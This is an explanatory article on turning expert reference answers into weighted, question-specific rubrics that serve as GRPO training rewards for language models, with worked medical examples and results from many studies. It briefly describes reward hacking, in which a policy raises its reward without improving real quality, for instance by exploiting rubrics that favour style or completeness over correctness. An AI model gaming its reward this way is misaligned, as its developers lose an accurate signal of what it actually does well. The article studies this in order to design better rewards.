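# Instance-specific rubrics from expert reference answers as training rewards for language models

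## From an expert's answer to a reward: the background

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a question, a procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Many questions in medicine, science and law can't be checked this way, even when an expert has written a good answer. One way to get a reward from the expert's answer is to use it to create an instance-specific rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that one question. A second language model then scores each new response against the rubric.

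*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood), with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The question comes with a reference answer, which is a good answer written by an expert or used in place of an expert's. Its writer multiplies the deficit by the body weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, explains that correcting the full deficit at once is risky, and recommends about 150 mEq.

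A program could search each response for the figure 150, but it would pass a response that reached 150 through faulty reasoning and fail one that expressed the same dose as three 50 mEq ampoules. It also wouldn't check whether the response explained why to give less than 780, which matters as much to the patient as the arithmetic.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop in three steps: sample responses from the policy, score each with a single number, and change the policy's parameters to favour the higher-scoring ones. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty keeps the language fluent and limits reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward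 without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

The policy can learn only from what it writes. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A reward that gave credit for near misses could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. This finding comes from a toy task, but it is relevant to medical questions because a small model may rarely write a fully correct answer but quite often write a partly correct one.

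A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by a fixed rule, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on rubric rewards, grew up with rewards of this kind. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses the group's average as the expected reward. The advantage of response *i*, the number that drives the update, is

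Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four responses to the bicarbonate question receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, dividing by the group size as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) does, is about 0.224. The advantages are therefore +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, and every word in a response carries the same advantage, so a false sentence inside the best response gets a push upward along with the rest. Real groups are larger: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16.

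A judge that marks every response 0.2 too low doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the error. But if every response gets the same mark, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how learning stalls in this way when the responses in a group are too alike. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce the same advantages as the widely spread ones above, so differences that may be only scoring noise can drive a full-sized update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but omits the division.

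### A model as the judge

When no program can compute the reward, a language model can supply it. In the simplest method, direct scoring, a model called the judge reads the question and the response and returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. In the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used, 1 means very poor and 10 means excellent, with no further guidance.

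But such a judge needs knowledge of the subject. Wolfe's explanatory essay *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the common faults of model judges: they tend to favour long responses and their own responses, they grade poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and they may cluster their ratings around one value. On the bicarbonate question, a judge that wrongly treats 780 mEq as the correct dose will reward the dangerous answer. A judge that rates nearly every response 7 gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

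### Three candidate rewards

Reference scoring gives the judge the expert's answer, so the judge no longer has to work out the dose. It returns one rating from 1 to 10, as before, but the rating now measures how well the response compares with the reference. The judge must still decide on every call how much each difference matters, such as whether leaving out the formula is worse than leaving out the warning, or whether a sound point that is absent from the reference should count for or against the response. These decisions are not written down, so nobody can inspect or correct them.

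A preference reward model is trained on a different kind of data. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses, and developers train a separate model to predict those choices. Its output then serves as the reward for every question. This is the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is widely used because it works in any field where someone can compare two answers. Wolfe notes three drawbacks: developers must collect many comparisons, each choice merges every aspect of quality into one label, and the model can learn to reward length or formatting. The expert's answer to the bicarbonate question also plays no direct part in scoring. The reward model may have learned what careful medical prose looks like without having seen a comparison in which the dose determined the better response.

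An instance-specific rubric sets out what matters before any scoring starts. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model read the bicarbonate question and its reference answer and write seven weighted criteria. The table lists shortened versions of the criteria and applies them to two invented responses. Response A restates the patient's values, applies the formula and recommends giving all 780 mEq. Response B, which is two sentences long, recommends giving about 150 mEq over four hours and advises against correcting fully at once, because overcorrection is dangerous.

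| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before the adjusted dose | 3 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | not met |
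| Reads the base deficit as severe, calling for caution | 2 | not met | not met |
| Fault: omits the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | present | absent |

In weighted-sum scoring, the judge checks each criterion separately. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the largest possible sum, which here is the total of the positive weights, 22. Response A scores (5 + 3 − 1)/22, or 0.32, and response B scores (5 + 4)/22, or 0.41. The order is right, but a clinician would surely put the two much further apart. The small gap comes entirely from the weights. In whole-rubric scoring, the judge reads all the criteria together and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, so the weights influence the rating but don't determine it. Developers can also give the scoring model both the rubric and the reference answer, as *PaperGym* (2026) does in training models to write research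 plans.

A verifiable reward turns out to be the smallest possible rubric. For a rubric of *k* criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, Gunjal and colleagues write the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If *k* and the weight are both 1 and the only criterion is "the final answer matches the known answer", the formula reduces to r = c₁, the ordinary reward for a mathematics problem. The same training loop therefore works with one criterion or many, but adding criteria changes two things. First, responses can earn partial credit. If all four responses in a group miss the 150 mEq dose, a check on the dose alone gives four zeros and the model learns nothing, while the longer rubric can still rank a response that explains partial correction above one that does not. Second, a model has to do the checking instead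 of a simple program. A program that compares two numbers rarely errs, but a model that judges whether a response "explains" something errs regularly, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards as strongly dependent on the quality of the verifier.

### Why copying the answer is something else

The most obvious way to use a good written answer is to train the model to reproduce it. Supervised fine-tuning does this by raising the probability of each successive word of the expert's text. *DeepSeekMath* compares this method with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of texts and weights every example equally, while GRPO uses responses generated by the policy itself, and the reward determines whether each response is made more or less likely, and how strongly.

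Training a model to copy a reference answer rewards one wording out of many good ones and gives no information about the mistakes the model actually makes. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, describe another problem, which affects all training on someone else's text. The model practises continuing the other writer's sentences, but in use it must continue its own, and small departures from the kind of text it trained on build up. Reference answers can also be poor examples of style. One chemistry question in the data of Gunjal and colleagues asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene and why, but the whole reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. A model that copied it would learn to skip the explanation. The rubric written from the same sentence has criteria for the polarity of the solvents and for the chemistry behind the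 difference in solubility.

Gu and colleagues compared training methods for Qwen3-8B on six science and reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 65.9 before this training, 65.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 69.2 after GRPO and 69.6 after GRPO with rubric rewards. Most of the gain came from the model learning from its own attempts through GRPO, and the rubric rewards added only 0.4 points.

### From grading to training

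Developers trained language models with written principles before they used rubrics for single questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) begins its history of the field with Constitutional AI in 2022, in which one fixed set of principles guided a model's feedback on every kind of request. Rule Based Rewards followed in 2024 and built a reward for safe behaviour out of short written rules.

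Grading answers by criteria specific to one question became prominent. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. Some of the conversations came from models and some from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. A group of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares its design with HealthBench's, reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Of these, 39% assess completeness and 33% accuracy, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public re-implementation of the test. The rest assess awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

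Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *HealthBench-Psych*, where they reproduced the procedure. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives one criterion at a time and returns yes or no. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. This score can fall below zero. For example, a response that earns 4 of 22 points but commits a fault worth −8 gets −0.18. Only the average over all conversations is cut off at 0 and 1. The judge's verdicts are fallible. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 against physicians' verdicts on an agreement measure whose maximum is 1.

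Inspect Evals lists HealthBench scores of 0.13 for physicians writing without AI and 0.60 for OpenAI's o3. Much of this gap is probably due to how much each wrote, since many of the criteria concern completeness. Developers have still adopted the test widely, and Flathers and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report results on it.

Two months after HealthBench appeared, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train a model, where HealthBench had used them for testing. Few collections of physician-written rubrics existed, so they had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, based on the reference answers. They then used the rubric scores to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They reported HealthBench results up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than with direct scoring, and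 a smaller gain over reference scoring. They published the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. By then, large developers had taken up the idea. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, reports a reward for general tasks in which every prompt has its own rubric.

Most of the 2026 variants change one part of this recipe. Some concern where the criteria come from. *ClinAlign* (2026) compares model-drafted rubrics with versions revised by physicians, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the reference answer with evidence gathered through research, for questions that have no definitive answer. Others change how the reward is calculated. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses from one another. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical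 model from educational testing to estimate a response's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. They report a gain of 1.7 points over standard GRPO, measured by criteria similar in kind to those in the reward. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, revise the rubric during training, since a criterion that every response meets no longer distinguishes between them. On video tasks, their best version beat fixed rubrics by 3.82 points on average. Gu and colleagues depart furthest from the original scheme. They show the rubric to a second copy of the model, which then guides the policy word by word, without combining the criteria into a single number.

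## Writing the criteria from the expert's answer

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues needed criteria for about 40,000 questions, so they had a language model, the generator, write them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and o3-mini (released in January 2025).

### What goes in and what comes out

The generator receives the question, the reference answer and about a page of instructions. It returns a list of items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Its input includes no responses from the policy, so it has to predict which mistakes the policy will make.

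The instructions follow four requirements. The criteria must rest on expertise, meaning the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions in the reference answer. (Gunjal and colleagues use the word loosely, since they also accept reference answers from stronger language models.) The criteria must also cover more than accuracy: the medical prompt lists completeness, style, depth of reasoning and empathy, among other qualities. They must differ in importance, which the generator marks with one of four categories:

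| Category | Used for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks, without which the response is invalid | 5 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 3 to 4 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes and omissions common on this question | −1 or −2 |

Finally, a reader with no expertise must be able to check each item on its own, without looking anything up. "Gives the correct dose" fails because the reader would have to know the dose, while "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" passes because it states the dose. The generator copies the expert's knowledge into the criterion, so the judge only has to compare two pieces of text. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by showing the judge only one criterion and the response, without the question.

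The generator may write between 7 and 20 criteria, depending on the complexity of the question, but it stayed close to the minimum, with an average of 7.5 per question. The two resulting datasets contain 20,166 medical and 20,625 science questions. A typical medical rubric has two or three Essential items, two or three Important ones, one or two Optional ones and a single Pitfall. Half of the medical questions ask for a diagnosis and 16% concern treatment, while nearly 90% of the science questions come from physics and chemistry. All the questions come from public collections, and Gunjal and colleagues used the reference answers unchanged.

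### Two rubrics compared

The procedure works well on the bicarbonate question. The table condenses the question's seven criteria and gives the category each weight implies and the most likely origin of each criterion.

| Criterion | Category, weight | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential, 5 | Calculation in the reference |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential, 5 | Recommendation in the reference |
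| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important, 4 | Warning in the reference |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before the adjusted dose | Important, 3 | Calculation in the reference |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important, 3 | The question |
| Reads the base deficit as severe, calling for caution | Optional, 2 | The question and the generator's own knowledge |
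| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall, −1 | Warning in the reference, turned into a fault |

Nearly everything here comes from the expert's answer or the question. The boric acid question is an exception because its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol as a better solvent than benzene, which supports only one criterion. The instructions require at least seven, so the generator had to add the rest, including those on polarity and the chemistry behind the difference.

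Those additions are reasonable because the question requires a reason, the reference answer gives none, and any model of this period can correctly explain that boric acid's hydroxyl groups form hydrogen bonds with ethanol and not with benzene. But these criteria come only from the generator, so nothing in the reference answer would have corrected a mistake in the chemistry. A one-line reference answer to a question about a rare drug interaction would leave the same gap, and the generator would be much more likely to fill it incorrectly.

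When every rubric must have a fixed minimum number of criteria, the questions whose reference answers contain the least need the most padding. In *ARES* (2026), the number of criteria instead increases with the question's difficulty, so an easy question gets only a few criteria about its central fact. A model writes the question, reference answer and rubric together from one source document, so all three have the same factual basis.

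### Correct answers that differ from the reference

Even a full reference answer isn't enough to identify the expert's standard, because the same answer would meet many different standards. The bicarbonate expert recommended 150 mEq, but the answer doesn't show whether 100 or 200 would also have been acceptable. The expert used a formula, but perhaps only out of habit. The expert also explained the danger of full correction, which a colleague might consider essential or merely courteous. The generator has to settle these points from one example when it writes a criterion and picks a weight.

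A response might skip the formula, recommend about 150 mEq, explain why the correction must be partial, and tell the doctor to repeat the blood test before giving any more. A clinician might well prefer it to the reference. It would still lose 8 of the rubric's 22 points for omitting the formula and the steps to 780, and it would gain nothing for the repeat test, because no criterion mentions one. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so those that follow the reference's route will tend to rank above this one. Unlike a model trained to copy, the policy can choose its own wording, but the reward still pulls its content towards what one expert happened to include.

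*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a needless criterion. A question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a plausible criterion requires the response to check the options in at least two separate steps. A response that justifies the right choice in one step, by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, fails this criterion. In another example, a rubric has one criterion for the correct answer, Canberra, and two for style. A wrong response that meets both style criteria outscores a right one that meets neither.

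The medical prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used describes the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive; use it only as guidance", so the generator may add criteria. But the prompt doesn't tell the generator to consider what other correct answers would look like, and the requirement that each item be checkable on its own discourages this. Every good answer would meet a criterion such as "recommends a safe first dose", but the judge must know medicine to apply it. Changing the criterion to "recommends about 150 mEq" makes it usable by a weaker judge but excludes some good answers.

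Careful wording can ease this conflict. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tell their judge that a response need not contain the examples a criterion lists after "such as" or "including". A response that mentions cramps as a side effect of iron tablets can therefore meet a criterion whose examples are nausea, vomiting and constipation. The bicarbonate item could similarly read "recommends a first dose well below the full 780 mEq, such as 150 mEq". A non-expert could still check it, and it would no longer depend on one expert's number. Deciding whether 300 mEq should pass would still require medical judgment.

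### The wording of pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues are inconsistent about the Pitfall category. They write that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns credit by meeting them. In weighted-sum training they gave each pitfall a weight of +0.8. Yet both of their generation prompts call for negative weights on pitfalls, and the medical prompt also requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", as the bicarbonate pitfall does.

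Mixing the two conventions can reward a fault. A response that leaves out the risks of overcorrection meets the criterion "does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection". It loses a point if the weight is −1, as intended, but earns a reward for the omission if the weight is +0.8. The paper doesn't explain how the training code reconciled the wording with the weights. The damage is probably smaller in whole-rubric scoring, since a competent judge can see from the label "Pitfall" that the item describes a fault.

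Generators also make the opposite mistake. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, an open model from April 2025, write criteria for HealthBench questions without a reference answer. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, the model wrote ten criteria, five of which give negative points for good behaviour. For example, "Does not downplay the urgency of complications" carries −4. The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative weights to −17, so a response that does everything right scores zero. Across 300 questions, physicians' answers averaged −0.035 on criteria written this way and 0.366 on the physicians' own criteria. Reversed signs would explain at least part of that difference.

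Leaving pitfalls out seems to do little harm. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 38.4% on HealthBench after training without them and 37.2% after training with them. They suggest that a generator can't easily predict how a policy will fail, which fits the procedure, since the generator is never given the policy's responses. Li and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction, 66.2 without pitfalls and 63.2 with them, and attributed it to their judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria.

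### How much the expert's answer adds

If the generator can supply criteria from its own knowledge, as it did for boric acid, the reference answer may be unnecessary. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, where many questions come with both a physician's answer and physician-written criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of these questions with GRPO and whole-rubric scoring, varying only the source of the criteria. They tested each model on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

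| Source of the training criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Generator, with the physician's answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| Generator, without the physician's answer | 32.0% |

Using the physician's answer raised the score by 3.9 points. More surprisingly, criteria that a model drafted from that answer did as well as criteria the physicians wrote, even though the test uses physicians' criteria and so might have favoured the latter. The top two rows differ by 1.1 points, which is too little to rank them. In a separate experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, what appears to be the same set-up as the top row scored 37.2%, so a repeat can evidently shift a result by more than a point. The 3.9-point gap is harder to dismiss, though it too comes from one comparison on one small policy.

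Tkachenko and colleagues gave physicians' answers to their generator as examples rather than as ideal answers, because the answers score poorly on HealthBench's own criteria. They can probably still improve a rubric because even a short, incomplete answer shows what a physician considered most urgent. The generator can add missing detail more easily than it can guess those priorities.

Tkachenko and colleagues also report relevant results, without training a policy. They ran another group's trained rubric generator with the question alone and again with added context. They used its rubrics and experts' rubrics to rank the same eight responses to each question, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On HealthBench, where the context included a physician's answer, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.28. On a set of finance and law questions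 with experts' step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.23 to 0.35. But the context also contained sample responses from a model, and on a set of consumer questions those samples alone raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.30. On a fourth set, with only 28 tasks, the samples lowered it. Expert material probably helps, but some of the gain may come from the sample responses.

### The choice of generator

Gunjal and colleagues also compared generators, this time without giving any of them the reference answer. The training and test questions again came from HealthBench.

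| Generator, without reference answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

They conclude that more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. GPT-4o's lead supports this, but the rest of the table offers little support. The smallest Qwen model beat one more than four times its size, and most gaps between models are no bigger than the variation between repeats. The reference answer mattered more than the choice of generator. Giving it to o3-mini raised the score by 3.5 points, while the best and worst generators in the table are 3.1 points apart.

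When the criteria were written from reference answers, the choice between GPT-4o and o3-mini as the writer mattered more on medical questions under weighted-sum scoring than under whole-rubric scoring. After training on the 20,000 medical questions, the policy scored 31.9% with GPT-4o's criteria and 31.1% with o3-mini's under whole-rubric scoring, compared with 29.8% and 25.6% under weighted-sum scoring. A judge that reads the whole rubric can ignore a badly written criterion, but a weighted sum always counts it, so flawed criteria probably do more harm under weighted-sum scoring. On science questions, o3-mini's criteria led to slightly higher scores under both methods, but the scores varied too much between runs to show which model wrote better criteria.

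### Drafting from several responses

One way to depend less on a single answer is to use more of them. Li and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built the largest example, a dataset of about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A generator drafts a rubric from the question and a reference response, following written principles, such as that each criterion should test one thing and that several graders should reach the same verdict.
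2. Different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from November 2025, produce parallel drafts, and a model merges them.
3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring responses and adds stricter criteria for whatever separates them. "Is the code correct?" might lead to a check on how efficiently the code handles an unusual input.

The pipeline doesn't need an expert, since the responses in the third stage come from models. The standard is therefore the best that strong models produce. The first-stage prompt ties the criteria more closely to the reference than Gunjal and colleagues' prompt does. It describes the reference as "authoritative context" and requires criteria that enforce the reference's formatting even where the question doesn't mention it.

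The merging stage only partly corrects for narrow standards. Li and colleagues expect it to correct for them because each model overlooks different things, but the merging prompt combines two items only if they mean exactly the same thing and otherwise keeps both. An unusual requirement from one draft therefore stays in the rubric, and a good response that takes a different approach still fails it. Failing it lowers the score less, though, because each item is a smaller share of the longer merged list. Medical rubrics in the dataset average more than 30 criteria.

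In one sample rubric, a patient asks why their foot turns red when it is on the floor some weeks after ankle surgery. Five separate criteria concern the mechanism: changes in circulation after surgery, blood pooling under gravity, inflammation from healing, muscles weakened by the cast, and nerves that control the blood vessels. A surgeon could answer the question by saying that blood pools in the foot after weeks in a cast, and that this is harmless unless pain or swelling develops, but this answer would miss most of the five criteria.

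Training results still favour the longer rubrics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical questions using rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline, then tested the resulting models on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Rubric construction | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One draft by GPT-5.1 from a simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Plus principles and a reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
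| Plus merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Plus stricter criteria from top responses | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The second row adds 2.9 points on HealthBench, close to the 3.9 that Gunjal and colleagues gained from physicians' answers, although an unknown share of the 2.9 comes from the principles. Li and colleagues then kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. That gain of 14.4 points is much larger than the 5.3-point difference between the first and last rows of the table. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing 2024-era generators and their short lists, and less from the three-stage design. HealthBench also has many criteria for completeness, which favors a policy trained on long checklists.

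### What newer generators have changed

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now well out of date. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026) compares Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 as rubric generators. The clearest change since 2025 is that rubrics have become longer. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports an average of 24.4 criteria in GPT-5's rubrics, compared with 8.9 in a pool of rubrics from HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues, and one other set. GPT-5.1's first drafts for Tkachenko and colleagues averaged 20.6 criteria.

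Agreement with experts has improved less. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per question, then select, extend and prune them. They measured agreement with the experts' rubrics on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Averaged over four benchmarks, a single draft scored 0.36 and the finished rubric scored 0.43. On HealthBench, the finished rubric scored 0.39. These scores are low, but the eight responses being ranked came from strong models and may be close in quality, so small errors by the judge can reorder them. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report how well two experts' rubrics would agree, which would show how much room for improvement is left.

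*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote short rubrics for it from the instruction alone, mostly with four to six items. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better response about 58% of the time at best. With the human rubrics, accuracy was 27 points higher, and giving the models more computing time for their own rubrics barely helped. The models checked explicit instructions well but missed unstated requirements, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. In October 2026, GPT-5.1 reached only 59.8% on the same benchmark using the full procedure of Tkachenko and colleagues, counting only pairs in which its rubrics gave the two responses clearly different scores.

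This seems to contradict the earlier result in which generated criteria trained a policy as well as physicians' criteria did. Two differences probably explain most of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, while a training run averages over thousands of ordinary responses. Their models also had no reference answer, which might have supplied some of the unstated requirements. For example, an expert's answer about a walking tour might include rest stops that the question didn't mention.

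Newer generators also tend to share the same faults. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared rubrics written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 on 200 examples and found broadly similar scoring patterns. A human-revised version was generally stricter than all three. If the models are lenient in the same places, merging their drafts won't correct the leniency. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics.

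## Testing and revising the criteria

Experts can't review 40,000 generated rubrics, but developers can score a few responses of known quality with each new rubric and check whether the scores match their quality. Gunjal and colleagues didn't give their generator any responses, so even a small test adds information that the generator lacked.

### Ranking the expert above a model

The easiest way to test a rubric is to use it to score the expert's answer, which developers already have, and a model's answer to the same question. If the expert's answer is better but the rubric ranks it lower, training on that rubric will push the policy toward worse answers.

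Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran this test on academic writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*, work first announced in September 2026. They removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from good research papers and had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. Model judges preferred the model's section to the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Rubrics made this worse. GPT-5.6 wrote a prompt that generates a rubric for each missing section, and under those rubrics the model's section scored higher every time.

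Rubrics of this kind tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A section that summarized the whole paper therefore scored well, while the human author's version lost points for details left out on purpose.

To fix this, Li, Jin and colleagues revised the prompt that generates the rubrics. They used 52 examples from 13 papers, with eight papers for training and five for validation. In each of seven rounds, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 generated rubrics and scored the human and model-written sections. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, was then given the current prompt, the average gap (human score minus model score), and the examples where the model-written section had scored higher. It rewrote the prompt, within a fixed length, to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On the validation papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76.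 The learned criteria reward selectiveness, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

Over the run, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Most of the change therefore came from scoring the model's writing lower. The optimiser had labels showing which sections people had written, and its task was to make those sections score higher than the model's, so it may partly have learned to recognise human authorship. Testing on the validation papers doesn't rule this out, because the model's sections there would have the same telltale habits.

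Training results and human readers provide some independent evidence. Li, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on two successive sets of learned rubrics and kept a third set for testing. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the model rose from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, matching Claude 5.5 Opus. In a blind comparison on papers they had written themselves, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections 16 times and the untrained model's twice. That is a clear result for 18 judgments, but the judges had invented the method, and they did not compare the model's sections with the human originals. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), one of the researchers, Jason Weston, announced that the team had solved the problem of AI slop. The evidence across all tasks was 38 human judgments, including these 18.

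In medicine the test is harder to interpret because the expert's answer isn't always better. Physicians' answers to HealthBench questions score poorly even on criteria that physicians wrote, so a model's answer could deserve a higher score than one a physician wrote in a hurry. If a rubric scores the model's answer above the expert's, that is a reason to have someone read both answers. The rubric is wrong only if the expert's answer turns out to be better.

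### Telling the policy's responses apart

A rubric can rank an expert above a model and still provide no training signal for GRPO if it gives every response from the policy the same score. The same is true of a single criterion. If all 16 responses to the bicarbonate question use the patient's weight correctly, the judge checks that criterion 16 times with no effect on training.

Developers can check this before training by sampling from the policy. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a question and its rubric only if the starting policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but focuses training on criteria that the current policy can still learn to meet.

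The test should include strong responses as well as weak ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking to rewards that fail to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. A rubric may separate a sound bicarbonate answer from nonsense yet give a competent answer and an outstanding one the same mark. This matters late in training, when most of the policy's answers may be competent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore refine their rubrics by comparing good responses that differ from one another.

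Criteria must do more than separate responses, since a criterion about length does that very well. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric generator trained with GRPO. The generator earns a reward of 1 when its rubric gives the response people preferred a higher score, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. The paper treats matching people's preferences as a different goal from fidelity to the task and measures the two separately.

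### Faults in single criteria

A rubric that ranks responses well overall can still contain bad criteria. "Recommends a reduced dose and explains the risk" is compound, so it is unclear how the judge should score a response that does only one. "Discusses treatment appropriately" is vague. A criterion that gives the full deficit as 78 mEq is wrong, so even a judge who applies it carefully will score responses incorrectly.

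Redundant criteria are harder to spot. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that shows the steps to 780 mEq almost always earns the points for applying the formula too, so the calculation counts for more than the recommended dose.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the text of rubrics alone and could partly predict the judge's verdicts without any response. Some of this is harmless, since difficult criteria fail more often whatever the response. More worryingly, judges often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed either the criterion or the response. This fault is easy to miss when reading a rubric, but negating a criterion can reveal it. If the judge accepts that a response "recommends about 150 mEq", it should reject the claim that the same response "does not recommend about 150 mEq". If it accepts both, the wording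 or the judge needs replacing.

### Splitting broad criteria and filtering the results

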